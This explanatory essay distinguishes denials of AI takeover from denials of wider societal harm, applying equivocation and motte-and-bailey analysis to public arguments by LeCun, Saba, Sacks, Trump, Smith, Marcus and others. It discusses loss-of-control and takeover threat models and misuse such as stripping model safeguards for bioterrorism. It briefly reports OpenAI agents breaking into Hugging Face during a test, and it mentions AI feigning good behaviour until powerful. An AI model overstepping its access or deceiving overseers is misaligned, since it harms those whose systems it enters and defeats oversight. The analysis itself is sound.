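# "AI is not dangerous": telling the denial of AI takeover from the denial of harm to society

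## The two claims, and how an argument slides between them

"Current AI is not dangerous" has two common meanings. One is that the AI systems now in use will not take control of human affairs. The other is that they will not cause a disaster for society in any way, whether through how they work or how people use them. Those who make or attack the claim often don't specify which meaning they intend, and people then treat evidence for the narrower claim as evidence for the broader one.

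The public dispute over AI's dangers intensified in 2023, and the ambiguity was there from the start. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe two appeals from that year. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization to "nonhuman minds". The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, then gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Institute's letter describes a route to disaster, in which machines surpass their makers, while the Center's statement names an outcome without explaining how AI would cause it.

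An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. A takeover happens when AI agents gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A societal catastrophe is very large or lasting damage to a society or to humanity, and takeover is one of several routes to it. The no-takeover claim is that the AI systems in question will not take over. The no-catastrophe claim is that they will not cause or enable a societal catastrophe by any route.

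"Very large" is vague, and some of the vagueness is unavoidable. A bank's loss of half a billion dollars can be called a catastrophe, but it is far smaller than the ruin of a country. "In question" matters too, because a claim about this year's chatbots needs different evidence from a claim about the systems laboratories build next.

### Routes other than takeover

Stories of takeover usually begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Other dangers don't require misalignment. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. Power concentration, in which a few people use AI to gain extreme control over others, would be easier with obedient systems than with rebellious ones. Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, and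 it requires no rogue system or single culprit. It includes gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

The risk chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, has entries on eight kinds of risk. Four concern malicious use: criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Two concern malfunctions, covering reliability and loss of control. The last two concern the labour market and human autonomy. The number of entries doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, and some of these harms could stay well short of a catastrophe, but refuting every takeover story would address only part of the entry on loss of control.

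Denying takeover denies only part of loss of control, which is a wider category. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until oversight no longer works. Oversight can fail in the passive case because the systems decide in ways too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or because nobody has a reason to check. A takeover is an extreme case of active loss of control. Passive loss of control doesn't require an AI agent to seize anything, so a person can consistently deny that takeover will happen and still expect humans to lose control.

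According to the 2025 report, researchers had given most of their attention to active scenarios that nobody intended, which probably helps explain why "AI risk" so readily suggests a rebellion. The academic literature on existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or something comparably final) has a similar emphasis. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and describe the worry as being about power-seeking intelligences that seize control of infrastructure or humanity. Their sample may exaggerate this emphasis, since "rogue AI" was one of their search terms.

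### How the claims bear on each other

Let T stand for "the AI systems in question will take over" and C for "the AI systems in question will cause or enable a societal catastrophe". If a takeover counts as a societal catastrophe, then T implies C, and so not-C implies not-T (the contrapositive). In that case, showing that the systems will not cause or enable a catastrophe also shows that they will not take over.

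The no-takeover claim does not imply the no-catastrophe claim. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design and release a plague, and the system does exactly as they ask throughout. That would be a catastrophe without an AI takeover.

The starting assumption that takeover counts as catastrophe can be challenged. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A footnote adds that even irrecoverable loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though the likely results range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity, locked in indefinitely. Most people would count permanent rule by machines against humanity's will as lasting damage, however the machines ruled. Someone who hopes the machines would rule kindly may disagree,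 and for that person neither claim implies the other.

Two bad inferences are common. Skeptics argue that AI won't cause a catastrophe because it won't take over, while alarmed speakers argue that a takeover is possible because a catastrophe is. The two groups usually regard each other as opponents, but both assume that every AI catastrophe would be a takeover. The skeptics rely on the contrapositive of this premise, that without a takeover there would be no catastrophe, which is logically equivalent. Both inferences fail because the plague would be a catastrophe without a takeover.

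The skeptic who starts from "takeover would be a catastrophe" and reasons from "no takeover" to "no catastrophe" is denying the antecedent, while the alarmed speaker is affirming the consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry lists denying the antecedent among the formal fallacies, which can be identified from an argument's form alone.

Putting it in probabilities may help, since hardly anyone in this debate claims certainty. If takeover is one kind of catastrophe, then

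P(catastrophe) = P(takeover) + P(catastrophe without takeover).

An argument that AI agents are weak, or easy to switch off, addresses only the first term on the right, the probability of takeover. Even if it lowers that term to one in a thousand, the total could be one in a thousand or one in five, depending on the second term. (These figures are only for illustration.) Likewise, showing that the total is one in five does not establish any minimum probability of takeover, because the second term could account for all of it.

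Skeptics often argue that AI will not take over because present systems lack a particular ability. They frequently cite continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills and knowledge after deployment. Whether the lack of this ability also makes misuse or structural damage less likely is a separate question.

A person can hold both beliefs without inferring one from the other. They may think takeover is impossible on technical grounds and think misuse is manageable on quite different grounds.

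### Equivocation

Few people would write either inference out in full, because it looks wrong on the page. The step more often happens inside a single word. Equivocation is the use of one expression in two senses within an argument, so that the argument seems valid when it is not. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, gives an everyday specimen:

1. Bats are mammals.
2. Bats have handles.
3. So, some mammals have handles.

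Read "bats" as animals and the second line is absurd. Read it as sporting equipment and the first line is. An argument about AI can have the same build without looking silly:

1. A technology that is not dangerous needs no new laws.
2. Current AI is not dangerous.
3. So, current AI needs no new laws.

Suppose the speaker supports the second line by pointing out that a chatbot has no ambitions and cannot run anything without people's help. Those are reasons to think it will not take over. But if "dangerous" means "likely to take over", the first line is clearly wrong, since asbestos cannot take over and governments were right to restrict it. The first line is plausible if "dangerous" means "likely to do great harm by some route", but then the speaker's reasons no longer support the second.

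Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when an argument equivocates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the conclusion does not follow because the meaning shifts during the argument. Stoneham thinks the speaker intends one meaning throughout and the argument is valid on that meaning, but it fails to persuade because the speaker cannot give reasons for every premise while keeping to it. Stoneham's account is more useful here because it also shows how a person accused of equivocating can answer, by choosing one meaning and giving reasons for each premise under it.

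So the words alone may not show whether an argument equivocates. Stoneham discusses the argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality, which individual differences make impossible. "Equality" might mean sameness of outcome or equal treatment, and only the speaker's reasons could show whether the argument relies on both meanings. Stoneham adds that a single assertion can equivocate, even outside an argument, when the speaker intends one meaning but has reasons only for another. An example would be saying "Current AI is not dangerous" as general reassurance, based only on facts about agents.

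Using an official term like "loss of control" doesn't stop an argument from sliding between claims, because official definitions differ, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) shows. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, humans need only lose the ability to "reliably direct" a system. In November 2025, the *Playbook* found it implausible that products already on the market would meet the report's definition, but not implausible that they would meet the European one. Someone who says that nobody has lost control of AI could therefore be right under the report's definition but possibly wrong under the European one.

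### Motte and bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), described a kind of equivocation that is more like a habit than a single accident. He compared it to a medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dank but very hard to storm. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or something similar. The inhabitants want to live in the bailey, but they retreat to the motte when attackers press hard and come back out when the attackers give up. A motte and bailey doctrine likewise joins a strong claim, which its holders want but can only lightly defend, to a weak one, which they can easily defend but do not much care about. People argue this way when they advance the strong claim, retreat to the weak one under criticism, and then act as if the strong one had survived.

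Shackel's simplest case is the "Troll's Truism", an ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another, so that the truth of the first makes the second seem credible. Shackel's longest example is Michel Foucault on truth and power. In one place, Foucault defines truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition in Foucault's bolder sentences, they turn into ordinary remarks about institutions. A reader can test an article about AI in the same way, by replacing "dangerous" with "about to take over" and checking whether the article's advice to relax still seems to follow.

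Shackel thought the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. In 2014, after the phrase had spread, he added a correction. A doctrine cannot be a fallacy, because it is a body of propositions and not an argument. The fallacy is in how people use the doctrine, and its crudest form is "motte, therefore bailey". The retreat does not always depend on a word with two meanings. A speaker can also replace one clearly worded claim with another and hope that nobody notices.

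The version most people now know comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). Somebody makes a bold and controversial statement. When challenged, they claim to have meant only something obvious, and when the argument is over, they return to the bold statement. One of Alexander's examples is the "singularity". Some people predict it with certainty because, they say, the word only means a time when technology has become unimaginably different. At other times they use the word for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence, which needs much more evidence.

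For a skeptic who argues in this way, the bailey is the no-catastrophe claim and the motte is the no-takeover claim. The skeptic says "There is nothing to worry about" and, when questioned, retreats to "I only meant that ChatGPT is not going to enslave us". For an alarmed speaker, the bailey is that AI may take over, and the motte is that AI could cause a societal catastrophe in some way. When questioned about an AI rebellion, this speaker starts talking about bioweapons and election fraud. In both cases the bailey implies the motte (still assuming that takeover counts as catastrophe), so the motte is always at least as probable as the bailey, which makes it a good claim to retreat to.

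Shackel's account does not always fit, because for some people the easily defended claim is the one they care about. Some skeptics only wanted to rebut tales of robot rebellion, and are content once a listener agrees with them about that. Many people who warn about AI want rules against misuse and would not mind if everyone stopped talking about takeover.

### When the charge is fair

Saying that someone slides between the two claims accuses them of bad reasoning, and sometimes of dishonesty. A fair accusation should meet four conditions.

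1. The same speaker makes both claims, in one work or in several that the speaker means to be consistent.
2. The wording shifts from one claim to the other without notice.
3. The strong claim borrows its support from the weak one, so that the reasons on offer are reasons for the weak claim only.
4. The speaker gives no separate argument for the strong claim.

The last two conditions follow from Stoneham's analysis and matter most. A columnist might write that language models have no desires, that they will therefore never rule us, and that the fuss over AI safety is a waste of money. If the column ends there, the charge of equivocation holds. If the columnist also argues that criminals gain little from chatbots that they could not get from a library, the charge fails, because that is a separate argument for the wider claim, even if it is a poor one. The same test applies to an alarmed columnist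 who moves from engineered viruses to machine rule in a paragraph.

A change of position is not enough to count as sliding between the claims either. A speaker can legitimately give up the strong claim and defend only the weaker one, or return to the strong claim later with new evidence.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check because it requires proof that something is absent. A forty-word post has no room for a separate argument, and an editor often writes the headline. From either one, a reader can fairly conclude only that the support is missing there, since it may appear elsewhere. Even when the charge succeeds, the strong claim is only unsupported and may still be true.

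Accusers break the first condition most often. A newspaper reader sees one expert deny that AI will take over and another deny that it will do any serious harm, and concludes that "the skeptics" are playing a trick. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* explains that in any large discussion some people hold the strong claim, some hold the weak one, and others hold slight variants of each, all having formed their views more or less independently. To an opponent facing them all at once, they seem like a single adversary who keeps changing position. But an inference is something a person makes, so if one expert gives reasons for the no-takeover claim and asserts nothing more, another expert's careless optimism adds no premise to that argument.

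Shackel's position is slightly stricter. Shackel agrees that it is not a fallacy when different people say different things, but thinks people who declare their allegiance to a doctrine can fairly be held responsible for how it survives. That seems right for a group with a shared doctrine. But "AI skeptics" and "people worried about AI" are loose labels, mostly applied by outsiders, and few of the people they describe have committed to a shared doctrine.

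*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three groups. Group A consistently defends a sensible claim, group B consistently defends a crazy one, and group C asserts the crazy claim and retreats to the sensible one. A critic who has met group C accuses a member of group A. The member produces evidence that group A has only ever made the sensible claim, but no evidence can change the critic's mind, because the critic treats all of it as more motte. A commenter on the essay proposes making the charge only when "the self-same person" has made both claims. Others suggest asking the suspect to disown the crazy claim in public. A refusal is grounds for some suspicion, but it is not an assertion of the crazy claim, so the first condition remains unmet.

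An older objection concerns the accuser's motives. Shackel presented an early version of the idea at a 2003 conference in Windsor, Ontario, where Randy Harris responded with *Commentary on Shackel* (Harris 2003). In a passage quoted in an online discussion, *The motte and bailey fallacy*, Harris calls Shackel "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" and says he retreats to a siege engine while the postmodernists retreat to their tower. The complaint partly applies well beyond postmodernism, since it is easier to announce that a skeptic really means "AI can do no harm" than to answer what the skeptic wrote about agents. Alexander saw the danger as well. Two people who know the terms can accuse each other indefinitely because, as he noted, the charge has a mirror image, "weak-manning", in which a critic refutes the silliest real member of a camp in place of the rest.

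Alexander's solution is to drop the disputed word and argue about the thing it stood for. With AI, this usually takes one question: "Do you mean that it won't take over, or that nobody will do terrible damage with it?" Most speakers will pick one, which leaves a definite claim to check.

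## The view that AI is safe because it is not a capable agent

People who call current AI safe often argue that seizing control of the world would take a capable agent, and that a system that produces text on request is not one. They usually have in mind large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots. Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions.

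### What a takeover would require

AI agents that tried to take over would face opponents who reacted to them. The agents would need to keep pursuing their goals after setbacks and to plan over many steps, including steps that depend on how people respond. They would need lasting memory, since nobody can run a campaign of several months while forgetting each day's events. They would also have to learn on the job, because people under attack improvise defences that no training data could contain.

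In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLMs lacked four abilities or had them only in primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Later that year he told the Wall Street Journal that AI was dumber than a cat, according to PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*. He has since left Meta but took a similar tone in May 2026, when he called AI "just another set of tools", as Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*.

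The economics blogger Noah Smith made a related case in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023). Smith wrote that an LLM computes only when a person asks it something, and that if somebody left it running, it would probably just produce more text. He argued that chatbots seem more capable than they are because fluent conversation in humans comes with other abilities, such as doing physics or looking after one's own interests, so people assume a fluent machine has them too. He compared this to the gag in which people see a fake hand in a sleeve and assume there is an arm.

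The logic is good, because if a takeover requires several abilities at once, it can't be more probable than AI agents having the ability they are least likely to have. A skeptic who is wrong about planning and memory can still be right if agents can't learn on the job. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show, for each ability, that agents already have it to the necessary degree, that they could manage without it, or that developers can supply it from outside the model, for instance by having the model keep notes in a file. Much of the disagreement is about what degree is necessary, since LeCun allowed for primitive versions of these abilities.

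### Safe now, dangerous later

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, accepts much of this argument but is still extremely pessimistic. In February 2026 he told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that LLMs get most of their power from imitation. They are trained on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and they do roughly what people did in similar situations. They perform worse the further a task is from anything people have written down. Byrnes thinks some of these shortcomings are permanent. He used to say that LLMs would "plateau", but he dropped the word because a system can keep improving at some things without ever acquiring other abilities, as chess engines keep improving at chess.

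When Liron pressed him for his probability of doom, Byrnes reluctantly said ninety percent. He expects the danger to come from a later kind of AI that would work more like a human brain. It would learn quickly by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and plan using a model of the world. Byrnes thinks such systems will be ruthless unless somebody works out how to design their rewards, and he works on that problem. So he can agree with LeCun about the weaknesses of LLMs and still think AI will probably be a disaster.

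Even Byrnes's reassurance about LLMs is narrow. He said they would be unable to "wipe out humans and run the world by themselves", which denies only that they could do both. An AI system that helped to kill nearly everyone but could not keep the power stations running afterwards would be consistent with that sentence. Byrnes seems to know this. When Liron suggested that LLMs might destroy the world uncreatively, with ordinary programming, Byrnes treated that as a separate issue and encouraged people to work on LLM safety, and on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

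Liron had become slightly less worried for a different reason. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, surprised him with how much it could do, yet it finished its task and then waited for the next instruction. Its good behaviour reassured him, whereas LeCun is reassured by what he sees as AI's incapacity. People easily confuse these two reasons, but evidence that agents have become more capable weakens only LeCun's. Byrnes replies that the good behaviour of today's systems may be a poor guide to systems that work differently.

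### From "cannot plan harm" to "all is OK"

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, Walid Saba tries to prove that AI is safe by pointing to the abilities it lacks. He wrote the piece for the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, while he was a senior research scientist at Northeastern University. In it, he reassures a fictional aunt who has heard on the news that superintelligent AI threatens humanity.

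Saba starts by fixing the meaning of "dangerous". He leaves out natural disasters, and he leaves out the harm people do by misusing things, "say a rock or a knife or nuclear energy". To be potentially dangerous, and not merely able to cause damage, an entity must be able to decide on a goal such as annihilating humanity. It's an odd definition, under which a nuclear warhead is not dangerous, but he states it openly. LLMs fall outside it, he argues, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. He then supposes that some entity E can cause harm, and tries to refute the supposition in five steps:

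1. E must make a plan to reach its goal, which is to cause harm.
2. The plan consists of smaller goals.
3. E must know that it has reached the first of these before it starts on the second.
4. To know that, E must know what has become true in the meantime.
5. E cannot tell what is true, so E cannot cause harm.

If E is a hurricane, the same five steps lead to the conclusion that it cannot cause harm, because a hurricane cannot tell what is true. Yet Saba had just used hurricanes as an example of something that does cause harm. The mistake is in the supposition. If "cause harm" has its ordinary meaning, step 1 is false, because many things cause harm without a plan. The supposition should be that E is *dangerous* in his special sense. Step 1 would then be true by definition, and the argument would show at most that LLMs cannot set out to harm anyone.

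Step 5 is doubtful even for planned harm. A program that writes software can run its code, read the error messages, and move on once the errors stop. This is enough to get it from the first subgoal to the second, though philosophers may deny that it counts as knowing anything.

Saba then draws a broader conclusion, that LLMs "can never be harmful". He allows that gullible people may be harmed by trusting them, but says that LLMs are harmless "on their own". He also calls talk of an existential threat from superintelligent AI silly, and tells his aunt to sleep well "because all is OK".

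The charge that Saba equivocates on "harm" is fair by the four-part test in the previous section. Within a single article, he moves from "dangerous" to "cause harm" to "harmful" without noting the change. The later statements rely on the point about planning, and the article contains no argument that misuse is rare or manageable. It is less certain that he makes the no-catastrophe claim. His aunt was afraid of a superintelligence, and "all is OK" may only mean that she can stop fearing one. Still, a reader who fears engineered diseases gets the same reassurance, with no reason to accept it.

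He also moves from LLMs to superintelligent AI in general. His premises concern LLMs, and he argues that their defects come from their architecture and will not disappear with scale. That could support "never" for LLMs, but it can't show that worrying about superintelligent AI is silly, since somebody may build it another way, as Byrnes expects.

### Whether a lack of goals protects jobs

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who has advised Donald Trump on AI, went from the limits of AI systems to their effects on society in an August 2025 post. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post, which is mostly about competition. Sacks wrote that "doomers" had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, and companies kept overtaking each other. This is evidence against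 one route to takeover, and it does not depend on AI lacking some ability.

Sacks based his argument about jobs on AI's limits as an agent. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. They also needed context and heavy prompting, and people had to verify the output and repeat the process until it was useful. He inferred that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities).

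The point about objectives barely supports this conclusion. A company that replaces its bookkeepers with software sets the software's objective itself, and the bookkeepers lose their jobs whether or not the software has goals of its own. The point about prompting and checking is relevant, because somebody has to do both, but how many jobs it protects depends on how much checking is needed. If one person can check what ten people used to produce, the other nine will need new jobs unless demand grows. The amount of checking can also change quickly. Six months after the post, Liron, who has programmed since childhood, said he no longer really looked at his own code.

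So the argument is weak, but it isn't equivocation, because Sacks supports the wider claim separately with a reason that bears directly on employment. He also doesn't make the no-catastrophe claim, since the same post describes a dystopia of combined corporate and state power that he considers the most likely bad outcome. He adds that the race is "highly dynamic", so the situation could change.

LeCun rejects the predictions of mass unemployment on other grounds. According to Angelo, he told people to listen to economists, not to chief executives, who gain by exaggerating the power of what they sell. He also said there was "nothing qualitatively different" between earlier technological revolutions and this one. Neither reason is about takeover or any ability that AI lacks, so his denial of this harm to society does not depend on his denial of takeover.

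Angelo cites figures that fit LeCun's view, including a fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 6.4 percent in March 2026, but six months of data can't settle a prediction about the next ten years. The comparison with earlier revolutions also depends on the idea that AI is a set of tools. Tools have usually made workers more productive while leaving them some of the work. If AI agents could do a whole job, including the parts that new tools used to leave to people, history would be a weaker guide. LeCun's forecast about jobs therefore depends partly on his low opinion of AI's abilities, even though he doesn't infer one from the other.

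### A good record as evidence of safety

Experience with AI products can also reassure people, without any theory of agents. Casado's *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), a Fortune commentary by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls AI "tremendously safe". It immediately supports this by saying that AI has given us cars that drive more safely than humans, computers that diagnose better than doctors, and advances in fields from the arts to biotechnology.

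These examples are benefits, but a product can be useful in ordinary use and still do great damage elsewhere. Leaded petrol made engines run better but poisoned the air for decades. "Safe" can describe a car that rarely crashes or a technology that is unlikely to cause disaster. The benefits listed here concern the first meaning more than the second.

Casado has better evidence earlier in the piece. He says that OpenAI's GPT-2 was once supposedly too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People had also feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 American presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case. He wants regulators to focus on marginal risk, the new kinds of risk that AI adds to those of existing computer systems. For misuse, it is reasonable to ask what those new risks are, and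 he says that research had not yet answered that question.

His evidence is much better at ruling out frequent harms than rare, enormous ones. If AI had a hypothetical ten percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the probability of two years without one would still be 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Evidence from the models of 2024 is also a limited guide to more capable ones.

Casado is talking about harm to society from the start, and he hedges, writing that AI "appears" safe. He never argues that AI is safe because it cannot take over. A critic of the article could therefore object to the word "safe", but could not accuse him of inferring that there will be no catastrophe because there will be no takeover.

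### Short statements, and what Trump called a hoax

One-line remarks are hard to test because their meaning depends on the question. LeCun's best-known line from his 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal is "complete B.S.". The headline of a PC Gamer article presents this as his answer to whether AI will grow powerful enough to threaten us, which makes it close to the no-takeover claim. The article's text presents it as his answer to whether humans should be afraid of the future of AI, and the writer takes LeCun to mean that "we all have nothing to worry about", which is close to the no-catastrophe claim. The writer then objects that AI doesn't need to be smarter than a housecat to replace human artists, which is a good reply only to the second reading.

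Donald Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 present the same difficulty. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development or more oversight, he published a series of posts on his social network. In one, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In another, he said it was a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world, with robots "marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). The same day, he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

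The telephone remark is a plain denial of AI takeover, and the post about marching robots is close to one. The other post goes further, because "all other things bad" covers every harm that AI could do. Trump can hardly have meant this literally, since ABC News reported that on the same day he also credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which presupposes that an AI company could do something bad.

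None of these statements gives a reason why AI could not take over. Trump compared the warnings with the investigation into his links with Russia and with climate change, and blamed a conspiracy that pleased only China. Basu writes that a week earlier, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Even if some people had bad motives for warning about AI, that would barely change the probability of a takeover or any other catastrophe.

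Trump came closest to equivocating in his conclusion about policy. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Guardrails include rules against misuse, so a reader could think he was rejecting those rules because robots will not conquer the cities. But he had another reason, that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China. That reason applies to rules of every kind, so the fourth condition is not met and the charge of equivocation fails.

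Trump sounded different in November, when he said in a television interview that "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not put the United States well behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on whether he then opposed any form of "robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026, a Bloomberg story) or any form of "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The second wording could leave room for strict national laws, though in both versions he also opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology.

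Trump's published remarks don't establish a motte and bailey, though a critic might call them one, with the sweeping September post as the bailey. Conceding "some bad elements" contradicts the claim that "all other things bad" are a hoax, but it is consistent with calling a robot takeover a hoax. To fit the pattern, Trump would have to return to the sweeping claim afterwards as if it still stood, and on 19 November he was still conceding that AI had a bad side. His optimism about work is a separate claim, which he made months before the posts about robots. Axios' *From immigration to AI, 5 takeaways from Trump's NBC interview* (2026) reported that he told NBC in February that AI would be "the greatest jobs producer".

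### From "LLMs" to "chatbots"

Noah Smith's 2023 post is a better example of how to argue from the narrow claim to a wider one. After explaining why LLMs were not autonomous, he listed ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked how an LLM could cause each one.

Smith directly considered whether people could misuse chatbots to make weapons of mass destruction. He thought a chatbot might well teach terrorists to make them, but only by repeating published methods that a determined search would also find, so it would save time without adding much risk. He also considered chatbots that talk people into destroying themselves. He argued that cults and despots already try this, and that weapons are unsafe with or without AI if someone can be persuaded to set them off. He concluded that there was "no plausible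 mechanism" by which LLMs could end humanity. This is narrower than the no-catastrophe claim, since a disaster can be terrible and leave most people alive, but he argued for it by examining each route separately, so a charge of equivocation would fail.

He has since changed his mind about part of it. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published in 2026, he blames the gloomy tone of another recent post on a bad mood, but says that his fear of a catastrophe really has grown. He thinks his earlier post would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is a kind of user interface built on an LLM, which developers can use for much more than conversation.

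In 2023 Smith wrote that all LLMs do is talk, but coding agents changed his view. Code is also a language, and in one respect it is easier to learn, because a model can train on whether a program works. By 2026 LLMs could write and run software with little human involvement, a practice called vibe-coding. Smith now worries that AI could cause mass starvation by disabling the software in tractors, harvesters and food-processing plants when few people still know how to repair it. He ranks this risk fairly low because several companies make AI, and one system could probably repair what another had broken.

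Smith's greatest fear is bioterrorism. He imagines a terrorist who removes the safeguards from an advanced model and has it design viruses and hack automated laboratories to make them. The model obeys its user throughout. Smith does not know whether this is possible, but he expects economic pressure to push people out of the process in biology, as it has in programming.

He still considers a robot uprising unlikely in the near future. To do without humanity, AI agents would have to control mining, chip manufacture and robot production, and they will need human workers for years to come. He also thinks they would need some changes to how they work, such as a long memory. In terms of the probability sum in the previous section, he has considerably raised his estimate of catastrophe without takeover but kept his estimate of near-term takeover low.

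Smith's correction may understate how wrong he was. He quotes a report of a study in which researchers tested AI models and virologists on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8 percent right, while virologists with doctoral-level training averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise. These scores don't show that a model can help someone make a weapon, and Smith's original claim was about the models of early 2023. But the models in the study were answering questions, as chatbots do. If a chatbot can help a beginner work out why an experiment failed, it offers help that a search engine does not, even if nobody has turned it into an agent.

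## The view that takeover is far-fetched but harm to society is real

Noah Smith fears a robot uprising less than other dangers from AI, and so does Franzen. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Franzen worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some humans using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

People with this view accept the no-takeover claim, or something near it, but don't call AI safe. They differ considerably over how bad things could get. "Harm" can mean a hacked website or millions of deaths, so someone who denies takeover and admits harm may accept or reject the no-catastrophe claim. That depends on whether they expect the harm to be serious or catastrophic, and whether they think society could recover from it.

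Many experts also put other dangers first, at least for the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by centralization of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). These shares are too small to show a consensus, and because the question stopped at 2030, an expert who expected a takeover in 2040 could have given the same answers.

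### Marcus and "Mediocre AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticized LLMs as unreliable. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he agreed with LeCun that they were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not expect machines to radically improve themselves any time soon. He worried instead about "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that the critical variable is power, not intelligence, and that power often amounts to access. For example, he wrote that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

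On this view, an AI system that plans badly is less likely to take over but more dangerous than a competent one if somebody connects it to something important. Marcus pointed out that the company Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate more or less any software.

In the worst outcome he described, terrorists with LLMs, perhaps helped by mass propaganda, might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than the one that causes COVID-19. "Many, many people could die", he wrote, though maybe not everyone. He had "no earthly idea" how likely this was, but he thought the probability was not zero. His evidence was a Europol report, but the passages he quoted concern phishing, fraud, propaganda and terrorist financing, so the step to nuclear war is his own conjecture.

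He did not rule out a future takeover either. He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be harder to control.

Marcus was still blaming people's carelessness in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as a series of secret civilizations. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed a reply by Anil Seth, who writes on consciousness. Seth said that agents do not feel or want anything, and that talking as if they did distracts from OpenAI's lax sandboxing (the isolation of programs under test). His criticism of Patel's language is fair, but a program without feelings can still pursue a goal through other people's servers, so the reply is little help in judging how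 much damage such agents could do.

### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor have worked out this position in the most detail. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word is not meant to reassure. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that it "doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

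Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But capability has to turn into power before humans lose control, and they think people can intervene at that step. They say organizations don't give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI itself can help detect it.

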